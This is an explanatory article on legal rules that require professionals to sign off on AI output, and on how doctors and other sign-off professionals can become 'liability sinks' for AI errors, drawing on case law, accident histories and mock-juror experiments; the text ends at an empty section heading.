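# Human-in-the-loop requirements and professionals as liability sinks for AI error

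## What does it mean to require a human to sign off on AI output?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must review or approve an automated output before it takes effect. Software may draft a medical report, court filing or treatment plan, but a doctor, lawyer or therapist has to sign off on it, which means adopting it as their own, usually with a signature or a click. Such rules are common. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government decisions alone. Supporters say the rules protect patients and clients, while critics say they shift the blame for AI errors onto someone who had little power to prevent them.

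Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads chest scans and drafts the reports. The program marks one patient's scan as clear, and a radiologist agrees with the draft and approves it. The scan shows a tumour, but by the time another doctor finds it, the patient has lost months of treatment. At least three parties could be answerable: the radiologist, who signed the report; the hospital, which put the program into use (making it the "deployer") and set the radiologist's workload; and the vendor, which built and sold the program.

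A lawsuit over a misread scan can name several defendants even without AI, and an AI vendor would add one more. *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care* (Stempniak, 2026) describes a Georgia complaint whose defendants include a hospital, an emergency physician, a firm that reads scans remotely and a telemedicine company.

Who is liable for AI errors is in dispute. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that the health care provider remains liable in most US states when an AI tool goes wrong, and that hospitals and the leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will be responsible for more autonomous systems. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) that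 courts around the country are concluding that the companies behind AI systems are responsible for what those systems do. Both may be right, since Anderson was talking about health care and Hilbert about AI in general.

### Where the requirement comes from

Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual "involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". They deliberately made the definition broad enough to include a person who can do nothing useful, because the laws they survey regularly put such people into the process. Those laws, along with professional rules and contracts, require a human in the loop in different ways.

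A statute can require human review, as Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition by government agencies does. When an agency uses the technology to make decisions with legal effects on individuals, those decisions must be "subject to meaningful human review", which means review or oversight by trained people with the authority to alter the decision.

Professional rules often require human sign-off without mentioning software. Only certain licensed professionals may write a prescription, so a program can recommend a drug, but one of those professionals has to prescribe it. The rules have this effect even if the people who drafted them never considered software.

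Regulatory classification works by inducement. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment falls outside the definition of a medical device, and its developer avoids the expense of getting it through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on it. As Crootof and colleagues point out, the test concerns the developer's intention; nobody has to show that doctors actually check. Duke University's team worked closely with regulators to make sure that Sepsis Watch, its automated alert system for sepsis, qualified as decision support. (The exemption leaves out software that analyses medical images, so the vendor of the scan reader could not use it.)

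Vendors' own terms can also require human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds users of its Claude models, covers medical and legal recommendations about individuals, among other things. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" such a recommendation, with the authority to change it, before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. That person must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, plus a licence where the law requires one, and "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. An earlier version also required review by a qualified professional, but it placed responsibility on the firm rather than the individual, telling customers that "your business is responsible" for accuracy.

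A term like this does not determine what an injured patient can claim, since the patient never agreed to it. But it can considerably affect how a court views the vendor's role in the decision and how the companies divide the cost.

### Approving, monitoring and intervening

Approving each case is only one form of human oversight. Writers on automation often distinguish a human "in" the loop, who takes part in each decision, from a human "on" the loop, who oversees the process. Other systems leave the human "off" the loop altogether. A radiologist who approves every report is in the loop. A quality manager who checks the AI program's error rate each month, and could ask the hospital to withdraw it, is on the loop. The manager may notice a decline that no single report would reveal, but will not catch an error in time to help the patient it affects.

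Human oversight can also mean that a person must be able to intervene, without having to approve each action. For machinery that can injure people, Anthropic requires that a qualified individual be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person steps in or the connection drops. Limits on speed, force or dose must also be built into the equipment or a controller that works independently of the model, because a person with a stop button may react too slowly. US road safety regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control of the car less than one second before the first impact, which left the driver formally in charge at the moment of the crash but with no time to prevent it.

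A review requirement can also exempt decisions that favour the individual. Anthropic waives review, where the law permits, for certain decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered. Partial approvals still require review. The reviewer in such a scheme protects people from wrongful refusals, but a wrongful payment can go through without anyone reading it.

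Much also depends on which steps of a decision count as part of the loop. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when an organisation may leave a significant decision about someone "solely" to a machine. EU guidance says that adding a token human does not exempt a decision from this rule, because the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change it. Some scholars think even a nominal reviewer would exempt it. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, as cited by Crootof and colleagues, also object that the rule applies to the last step, so earlier automated steps can escape it even when they have largely determined the result.

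Bettelheim reports that legal and medical experts worry about hospital triage software misjudging how serious a case is without the attending doctor's knowledge. If the software wrongly sends a chest scan to the bottom of the queue, a radiologist's careful approval of the report a week later does not prevent the delay.

### Who pays when the signed report is wrong

The case against the radiologist would be for negligence. The patient has to show that the radiologist owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused an injury by doing so. Courts judge the radiologist against the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the resources available. They usually hear expert witnesses on what that standard requires.

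So a wrong report is not necessarily negligent. If competent radiologists would generally have missed the tumour too, the patient may have no claim against this radiologist. If they would have seen it, the AI draft is a weak defence, because US malpractice law has so far judged doctors against other doctors and given little weight to a program's advice. That could change as relying on such programs becomes ordinary practice.

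The hospital can be liable without having done anything wrong itself, because under vicarious liability an employer is responsible for its employees' negligence in the course of their work. Many US hospital doctors are independent contractors, which makes vicarious liability harder to establish, but a hospital may still be liable if it presented the doctor to the patient as its own. Either way, the claim ordinarily requires that a person was negligent. A patient needs a separate negligence claim to challenge the hospital's own conduct, such as its failure to check how well the program worked before buying it, and it is unsettled how much checking the law requires.

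The patient could also sue the vendor for negligence, but product liability looks more attractive because the maker of a defective product can be liable however careful it was. The defect may lie in the design (for instance, a model trained almost entirely on scans of one population), in the manufacture, or in a missing warning. US courts have mostly hesitated to apply product liability to health care software, which they have tended to treat as a service or as support for a doctor who makes the final decision. The sign-off that the patient sues the radiologist over is therefore also part of the reason the patient struggles to sue the vendor.

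Contribution and indemnity govern what the defendants owe one another once the patient has won. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 70 per cent of the responsibility to the radiologist and 30 per cent to the vendor. In some states the patient may collect the whole sum from either. If the radiologist's insurer pays it all, the insurer can then claim $300,000 from the vendor in contribution. Contribution is generally available only against someone the patient could have sued successfully, so a vendor with a good defence against the patient can usually defend itself against the radiologist's claim as well.

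Indemnity is a contractual promise by one party to cover another's losses. If the vendor has promised to cover the hospital for software errors, the vendor reimburses the hospital. A contract can also require the hospital to reimburse the vendor. These promises affect who finally pays, but in principle they don't change what the patient can recover.

### What the human is for

Whether it is reasonable for the radiologist to carry that loss depends partly on what the radiologist was there to do. Lawmakers seldom spell this out. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might fill. The list is illustrative, and one person often fills several roles at once.

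| Role | What the person is there to do | In the scan example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix outputs that are factually wrong, wrong for this individual, or biased | Spot the tumour that the program missed |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it fails | Read scans unaided when the program breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explain to the patient why the scan seemed clear |
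| Dignitary | Make sure that the affected person is more than a data record | Give the case a human being's attention |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Answer the malpractice claim |
| Stand-in | Demonstrate that someone has done something about the risks of automation | Put a name in the approval box |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Hold output to the pace of human reading |
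| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Keep radiologists employed |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who use it | Put the patient's symptoms into terms the program can process |

Most people expect the human who signs off to correct errors, and there is some evidence that people can. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged claimants for fraud, sent them questionnaires that often went unread, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't answer, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent in cases a human had reviewed. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, since this was not a controlled experiment. Taken at face value, though, the figures suggest that review removed a large share of the errors but still left an alarming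 number. Michigan settled a class action by committing to involve a human in every fraud determination.

Correction also includes cases where the program is right on average but wrong for a particular patient. For example, a tool that estimates surgical risk may assume that blood transfusions are available. Its estimate doesn't apply to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them, and a physician who knows the patient can point that out.

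Other roles have little to do with accuracy. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found in an experiment, which Crootof and colleagues cite, that people thought a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. A human who gives reasons might repair some of that, whether or not the reasons are good ones. (The effect was modest next to another: it mattered far more to people whether the data had come from a third party or had been gathered for the decision at hand.)

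The warm body role is the one that professions are least likely to admit to. Crootof and colleagues use the example of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, which prefers the phrase "augmented intelligence" because it stresses that AI assists doctors and does not replace them. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA can consistently want doctors to keep their role without accepting this liability, but only if doctors are there to correct the errors they can see and someone else pays for the rest.

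Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, describes an issue brief in which the AMA argues that doctors should not have to be the ones who protect patients from clinical AI when other people control much of its development and deployment. Crootof and colleagues make a similar distinction among people whose role is to be accountable. A person may legitimately answer for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Someone without those things can still absorb the liability, and becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

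### One mandate, different results

A person needs different things to fill each role. To correct errors, the radiologist must be able to change the report. To give reasons for the program's finding, the radiologist needs some insight into how the program reached it, but doesn't need the power to overrule it. To absorb liability, the radiologist may only need to be present. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to say which role they intend.

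A hospital might require a radiologist to approve every AI-drafted report. This makes someone accountable immediately, because there is a name on every report. It catches errors only if the radiologist has time to look at the images and does so. It only partly serves the justificatory role, because the radiologist can explain what the scan shows, but quite possibly not why the program classified it as clear. Colorado's definition of meaningful review requires training and authority but not adequate time, so a trained official with full authority and forty seconds per case would seem to satisfy it.

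An Alabama lawsuit shows how widely the roles can be separated, although the software applied fixed screening protocols and was not AI in the current sense. The facts come from the state Supreme Court's 2023 opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.*, published by Justia. In 2015 Joshua Sampson, who was 29 and whose father had died with a congenital heart defect, had a series of tests at a clinic that licensed HeartWise's screening program. Clinic staff ran the tests, HeartWise staff in Texas entered the measurements into the software, and the resulting report put his heart ultrasound in the "normal" range. A doctor at the clinic, Jeffrey Saylor, reviewed the report. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner then essentially told him that he had a clean bill of health. He died seventeen days later, and a private autopsy found a congenital heart condition.

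HeartWise maintained that the clinic's medical staff had "full discretion" over treatment and that it exercised no clinical judgment of its own. So there was a doctor in the loop, and Sampson's widow could sue him. But the review was a seriously incomplete check on the software. Saylor had reviewed a readout, and he testified that no one had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. This does not establish whether looking at the film would have saved Sampson.

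Bettelheim oversimplifies the result by writing that the developer, HeartWise, escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The court upheld judgment for HeartWise on negligence, for several reasons, but revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors because those defendants had never asked the lower court to rule on them. It also let a fraud claim against HeartWise proceed over what the company had told the public about its program. HeartWise had described the program in court as a screening tool, not a diagnostic one, but its brochure promised that the assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis".

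## How could signing off make a professional a liability sink?

The idea that a person can absorb the blame for a machine's failure came out of research on accidents in power stations, aircraft and cars. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) observes that human operators tend to become "liability sponges", taking the blame for failures that had several causes. Her own term, "moral crumple zone", compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, but an operator who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, and Elish distinguishes it from ordinary scapegoating because it results from how a system divides control between people and machines.

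### The accidents behind the idea

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers had accidentally cut off the feedwater while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup supply failed too, because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier. No gauge showed the operators directly how much cooling water was left, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

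Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily" on human error. The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but she points out that they were acting on wrong information, in a control room that other people had designed, after managers had left the problem with the pipe unresolved for weeks.

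Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the Airbus A330 switched to a mode in which its computer no longer prevented a stall. A junior pilot wrongly pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. When the nose rose further, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but the warning started again whenever a pilot did so. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

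French investigators listed several causes, including the warning systems, the crew's training and the crew's actions, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish traces the blame partly to how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. This autopilot had met its specification, so only the pilots could be said to have failed. Software sold as decision support for doctors is similarly shielded from blame, because the doctor formally makes every decision.

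In May 2026, however, the Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. A lower court had acquitted both in 2023 because it found "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that Airbus planned to appeal. Blame can therefore move from the operators to the companies, although here it took seventeen years.

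In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not work out what she was or that she was heading into its path. Uber had deactivated the automatic emergency braking and relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020), and declined to charge the company. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

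Vasquez is a less sympathetic figure than the phrase "moral crumple zone" might suggest. The authorities say she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone. Federal crash investigators concluded that her failure to monitor the road was the main cause and that Uber's ineffective oversight of its drivers was a contributing factor. She may well have been at fault and still have carried more than her share of the blame, because Uber had given her the task of watching a machine that almost never needs help and taking over in seconds when it does, which people do badly.

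Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine. In the mid-1980s it was involved in six known accidents in which patients received massive overdoses. The machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, and only patients' reports of pain could have alerted the technicians. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians did not appear able to prevent the harm, which suggests that a moral crumple zone needs someone who does. A doctor who has signed a report appears to have been able to prevent the harm, whether or not they could actually have noticed the error.

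### From crumple zone to liability sink

Elish was writing about public blame and left legal theories of liability aside. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, carried the idea into medical negligence. Their image is the heat sink, a component that draws unwanted heat away from the rest of a machine. A clinician becomes a liability sink by absorbing liability for the consequences of an AI's recommendation while having no part in how the AI reached it. (Tom Lawton, who is head of clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists himself among the competing interests as "a potential liability sink".)

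Their argument concerns English medicine, but one can put it in a general form that would also apply to lawyers and therapists:

1. The AI's output shapes the professional's decision.
2. The professional cannot inspect how the AI reached that output.
3. The professional's review cannot reliably catch the AI's errors.
4. The law still treats the decision as the professional's own.
5. The professional is the easiest defendant to sue.
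6. So liability tends to land on someone who had little control over the error.

The second step isn't enough to support the third, because a radiologist who has no idea how a program reads a scan may still catch its mistake by looking at the scan. Review becomes unreliable when the professional can't check the output independently, has no time to, or is inclined to trust it. The conclusion is also only a prediction about who will be held liable. Calling that result unfair requires a further premise, that liability should depend on control, which most people would accept up to a point.

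### The insulin decision

Lawton and colleagues use the example of a program that recommends starting insulin for a patient with diabetes, based on the coded data in the patient's electronic record. The doctor, who has also examined the patient and heard what the patient wants, can accept the recommendation or make a different decision. Under guidance from the National Health Service in England, a health professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

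Suppose the program is less accurate for people of this patient's ethnic background and the doctor doesn't know that. The doctor has some doubts about insulin but questions them because of the recommendation. The patient starts insulin, has a severe episode of low blood sugar, and sues.

To sue the software company, the patient's lawyer must find and prove a defect in an opaque program, which is slow and expensive even where the law allows such a claim. A claim that the hospital ran its systems badly, for instance by not training staff to use the program, is possible but unusual. A negligence claim against the doctor, whom Lawton and colleagues call "a softer target", needs less evidence and follows a familiar pattern.

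The doctor probably won't pay, because the hospital is vicariously liable. But a court must still find that the doctor was negligent, so the judgment records a mistake by the doctor and doesn't address the hospital's choice of software.

Overriding the program is risky too. If the doctor withholds insulin and high blood sugar harms the patient, a barrister will ask why the doctor rejected the recommendation. Deciding before consulting the program helps only if the program then agrees with the doctor. The doctor can escape the dilemma by switching the program off, which Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to do.

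Some of the same researchers later tested how clinicians experience this in simulated consultations, where practising NHS doctors used a mock AI tool with actors playing the patients (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025, *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*). In a consultation about whether to start insulin, one doctor felt "slightly under pressure" to start it because of the tool, and would otherwise probably have continued with lifestyle changes. Several doctors answered "Me" when asked who would be liable if something went wrong.

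These interviews show what some doctors feel and expect, not what courts do. The MPS Foundation, an arm of the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, funded the study. Doctors elsewhere seem less certain about the law. In an Alan Turing Institute survey that the same paper cites, only 30 per cent said they clearly understood who was responsible for an error made with an AI system.

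### What if nobody could have caught the error?

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, starts from much the same facts about US law as Lawton and colleagues, who fear that the doctor will be liable too often. Selbst, a law professor, mainly fears that nobody will be liable and that injured patients will go uncompensated.

Selbst's argument starts from the rule that a person is negligent only if reasonable care would have prevented the harm. With most tools, it could have, because a careful user can learn to tell when the tool is malfunctioning. Selbst argues that much decision-support AI is different because people buy it to find patterns they can't see themselves. Anyone can spot the error when a vision system labels a bus as a dog, but when a program recommends an unusual treatment for one particular patient, the doctor has no settled answer to compare it with. Even a bad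 outcome may not show that the recommendation was wrong, since the patient might have done worse on another treatment.

A doctor in that position either believes the program or doesn't, "almost as an article of faith". If using the program was reasonable, it can't be unreasonable to miss errors that no human could detect. A court that held the doctor liable anyway would be imposing strict liability, or liability without fault. Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to want that for every AI error, so he expects many patients to lose their cases.

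His example is a diagnostic tool that is much better than doctors at finding a condition in men but only slightly better at finding it in women. A woman dies after the tool misses her condition. If a doctor working without the tool had missed something that competent doctors find, her family could easily win a malpractice case. But this doctor relied on a program that was safer overall than an unaided doctor, and had no way of seeing the error. About as many women are harmed as before the tool was introduced, but now their families can't recover damages.

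Selbst says this differs somewhat from the usual legal problem of foreseeability. Everyone can foresee that a diagnostic program will sometimes be wrong and that a patient will suffer for it, but the doctor can't foresee which outputs are wrong, and only that knowledge would help. More transparent software would solve part of the problem. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model had learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because such patients got treatment sooner. They could see this pattern because they had built the model to be interpretable, and any doctor would know to distrust the pattern. But if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors wouldn't have known whether to trust the link.

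Selbst's conclusion is less definite for errors that people could detect but tend to miss. Some prescribing systems issue so many warnings that doctors stop reading them, and the systems log every warning they dismiss. A court could decide that a reasonable doctor can't attend to hundreds of alerts, or it could demand a level of vigilance that few doctors achieve. The second approach produces what Selbst, citing Elish, calls a moral crumple zone. He doesn't predict which approach will prevail.

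The two accounts are compatible, but they limit each other. If the program's mistake about insulin came entirely from its training data and no competent doctor could have noticed it, the doctor has a good defence and the patient may get nothing. If the doctor ignored something obvious, such as the patient regularly skipping meals, the doctor was negligent. The liability sink is most plausible between these extremes, where the mistake was mostly the program's but a very attentive doctor might have caught it. A court may then find the doctor negligent, and the doctor's side bears the whole loss because the vendor's share is hard to recover. That seems to be the real injustice, and it is narrower than the claim that doctors pay for errors they could never have seen.

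### Is the professional really so powerless?

There is a reasonable objection to each of the five premises. The objection to the first is that professionals choose to rely on the tool. As a doctor in the simulations said, "you can't blame a tool for the decision you make". This is persuasive in the case of a self-employed lawyer who buys a drafting program to save time, keeps the savings, and could have checked the draft.

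The argument for holding professionals liable for what they sign off on is much less persuasive when an employer mandates the tool. A hospital may build the program into its record system and schedule appointments on the assumption that doctors will follow it. On Selbst's analysis, if nobody can detect the program's errors case by case, only the decision to adopt it could have been careful or careless, and the hospital made that decision. The patient's easiest claim is still against the doctor, who may have opposed the purchase. I do not think a mandate excuses everything, and most courts would agree, since an employee who sees a plain error still has a duty to act on it.

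One objection to the second premise is that professionals have always relied on things they can't inspect. Few doctors could explain how a laboratory analyser works, and Lawton and colleagues compare AI with the automated reading of heart traces. Patients pay for a professional's judgment about when to trust such things. So professionals don't necessarily need to see inside the program, provided that they know where it tends to go wrong. Research by Mark Sendak and colleagues, which Selbst cites, found that clinicians at Duke developed a feel for Sepsis Watch over time. But Selbst doubts that this will happen everywhere, because vendors keep their error data secret and the same product can behave differently on each hospital's data.

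Professionals can also refuse to sign, which is the natural reply to the third premise. In the Alan Turing Institute's survey of 929 doctors, 54 per cent were confident they would ignore an AI recommendation they disagreed with. Doctors in the simulations found it harder, and one said that the tool "made me second guess myself quite a lot". The right to refuse helps only reviewers who can tell which outputs they should refuse, and experiments are needed to show how often they can. Refusing every output amounts to not using the tool, and an employee who is required to use it may not have that option.

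The objection to the fourth premise is that the public is safer when a named person answers for each decision. The patient knows whom to ask, and the professional has a reason to be careful because they could lose their licence. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way. Selbst adds that if responsibility moved entirely to manufacturers, professionals could escape their duty of care "by buying a fancier computer".

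This is a good reason to keep professionals answerable, but not to give them all the liability. The threat of liability makes people more careful only about errors they can avoid. Holding them liable for other errors may encourage them to abandon a useful tool, or to agree with it because agreement is easier to defend. It also reduces the pressure on the vendor, who can fix the software. Lawton and colleagues say they don't want clinicians to be exempt. They propose "Clinician responsibility plus", in which those who design, build and deploy the system share the liability.

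As for the fifth premise, insurance may protect professionals from the financial consequences of being easy to sue, but not from the other consequences of being found at fault. In the insulin case the employer pays, and in the United States a malpractice insurer usually would. However, US insurers must report malpractice payments made on behalf of an individual doctor to a national database, which hospitals consult when they decide whom to let practise. A British doctor in the simulations was unwilling to risk professional registration on the tool's statistics. Lawton and colleagues also describe the "second victim" problem, in which clinicians involved in a patient's injury can suffer depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and even suicide. Clinicians can normally learn from what happened, but this is difficult if nobody can explain the AI's error.

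Insurance also leaves the wrong parties bearing the loss if the vendor caused most of it. Premiums spread the cost among doctors or hospitals, and the vendor pays nothing unless someone can recover a share from it.

### Gaps and other sinks

A responsibility gap arises when something goes wrong and nobody is answerable. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that if neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, it seems wrong to hold either responsible. Selbst's uncompensated patients are in a legal version of this gap. They bear the loss because the doctor acted reasonably and nobody can prove a defect.

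A liability sink is a person who is answerable for an error but bears more than their share of the liability. Unclear accountability can lead to this. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computing makes accountability hard to establish, partly because so many people contribute to the software. Elish builds on her work by arguing that the nearest human operator is then held responsible. A sign-off requirement makes this easier, because it guarantees that there will be such a person and puts their name on the record. The patient may well prefer that arrangement, since having an insured doctor to sue is far better than having no one to sue.

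The economist Dan Davies coined "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for an organisation arranged so that nobody can be held to account for a decision. His examples include the airline employee who faces a stranded passenger but cannot depart from company policy. The passenger's complaint never reaches anyone who could change the policy. Lawton's liability sink is a person who absorbs liability, rather than a procedure that absorbs complaints.

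Suppose a hospital's managers bought a program that gives doctors advice on insulin. They relied on a committee's recommendation, the committee relied on the vendor's figures, and the vendor's contract left every decision to the doctor. Nobody in that chain has to explain why the program was in use. If a court then finds the doctor negligent and the patient is compensated, the managers may never have to ask whether the program gives the same bad advice about other patients.

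## Do jurors and the public blame the professional or the vendor?

When a person and a machine both make a mistake, people usually blame the person more, which fits the liability sink argument. But the difference ranges from large to barely noticeable, and the main medical experiments asked participants to judge only the doctor. In the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, jurors put most of the fault on a distracted driver but ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

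### When the program sees what the radiologist missed

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases much like the misread chest scan. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died.

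According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the facts. In one version, the radiologist worked without AI. In the other four, an AI program had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the program made mistakes.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72.9 per cent of participants sided with the patient in a brain-bleed case when the AI program had found the bleed and the radiologist had missed it. Half did when the program had missed it too, and just over 56 per cent did when no AI was used. In a lung cancer case, 78.7 per cent sided with the plaintiff when the program had found the cancer, again more than when it had missed it.

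So the large increase affected radiologists who overrode a correct program. A juror could reasonably think it worse to miss a bleed after a warning than without one. When the program was wrong too, which is the case that matters for the liability sink argument, half the participants still found against the radiologist, slightly fewer than when there was no AI. The program's error therefore did little to excuse the radiologist. Participants decided only whether the radiologist was liable, so the results can't show whether they would rather have blamed the vendor.

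Telling participants the program's error rate made a considerable difference. When both the program and the radiologist had missed the bleed, a third of the participants who were told the program's false omission rate (the share of its "clear" results that are wrong) sided with the patient, compared with half of those who weren't. Bernstein thinks that people tend to assume AI is "magic and gets everything perfect", and that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it isn't. This explains the cases where the two disagreed better than the case where both missed the bleed. In that case, participants may have reasoned that the bleed was probably hard to see if a program that rarely misses one had missed it.

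A radiologist can use this defence only if someone has measured the error rate and will disclose it. As Selbst noted, vendors often keep such data secret. The AMA is pressing for laws that would make AI companies disclose performance data. That data could help doctors in court even if it never changed how they read a scan.

The same group then tested whether radiologists could protect themselves by reading the scan twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, which the group published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a program that flagged the brain bleed and a radiologist who concluded that there was none. Nearly 75 per cent of participants found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the program's result, compared with 53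 per cent when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

The radiologist was equally wrong in both versions, so participants were giving credit for the procedure. That seems defensible, because a radiologist who reads the scan first forms an opinion before the program can influence it. The 53 per cent is also close to the figure for radiologists working without AI in the earlier study. This suggests that a second reading may remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing, although the two figures come from different samples. But a hospital could adopt double reading mainly for legal protection, and radiologists may not have time for it.

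Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, says of the pressure on radiologists, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He and Bernstein worry that radiologists will order unnecessary follow-up tests, which cost money and make patients anxious.

### Is it safer to follow the AI's advice?

Agreeing with a program might protect a doctor even when the program is wrong. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults and kept 1,356 after exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. A program recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every version,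 the doctor's decision harmed the patient.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means that the doctor is less likely to be liable. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults. The average ratings were:

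| Program's advice | Doctor's decision | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects, gives standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects, gives unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The two doctors whom participants rated highest had both followed bad advice. Tobia and colleagues point out that participants judged doctors more harshly for rejecting correct advice. This finding counts against the simplest version of the liability sink argument, in which the professional takes the blame for whatever the program gets wrong. It also gives doctors a selfish reason to agree with a program they doubt.

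Doctors who gave the standard dose against the program's advice were judged slightly more harshly in 2020 than those who accepted the unusual dose, and in 2023 there was no significant difference. Some legal scholars had expected doctors to avoid unusual AI advice for fear of being sued, because malpractice law favors customary treatment.

Tacconelli and colleagues consider their study a successful replication. The pattern did hold, but the effect was much smaller. Rejecting advice to give the standard dose lowered the doctor's score by 1.9 points in 2020 and only 0.7 points in 2023. The two studies recruited people through different survey companies, so this doesn't prove that the public has become less impressed by AI.

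Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 doctors at German university hospitals, because German courts give great weight to independent medical experts and don't leave the decision to lay jurors. The German doctors were more lenient than the American public, by about two-thirds of a point overall. But they too preferred a colleague who accepted advice to give the standard dose (6.03) to one who rejected it (5.31). Letting medical experts decide might therefore help doctors in general without removing their incentive to follow the program's advice. However, few of the doctors surveyed may have served as court experts, and those who have could judge differently.

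### Doctor, hospital or vendor?

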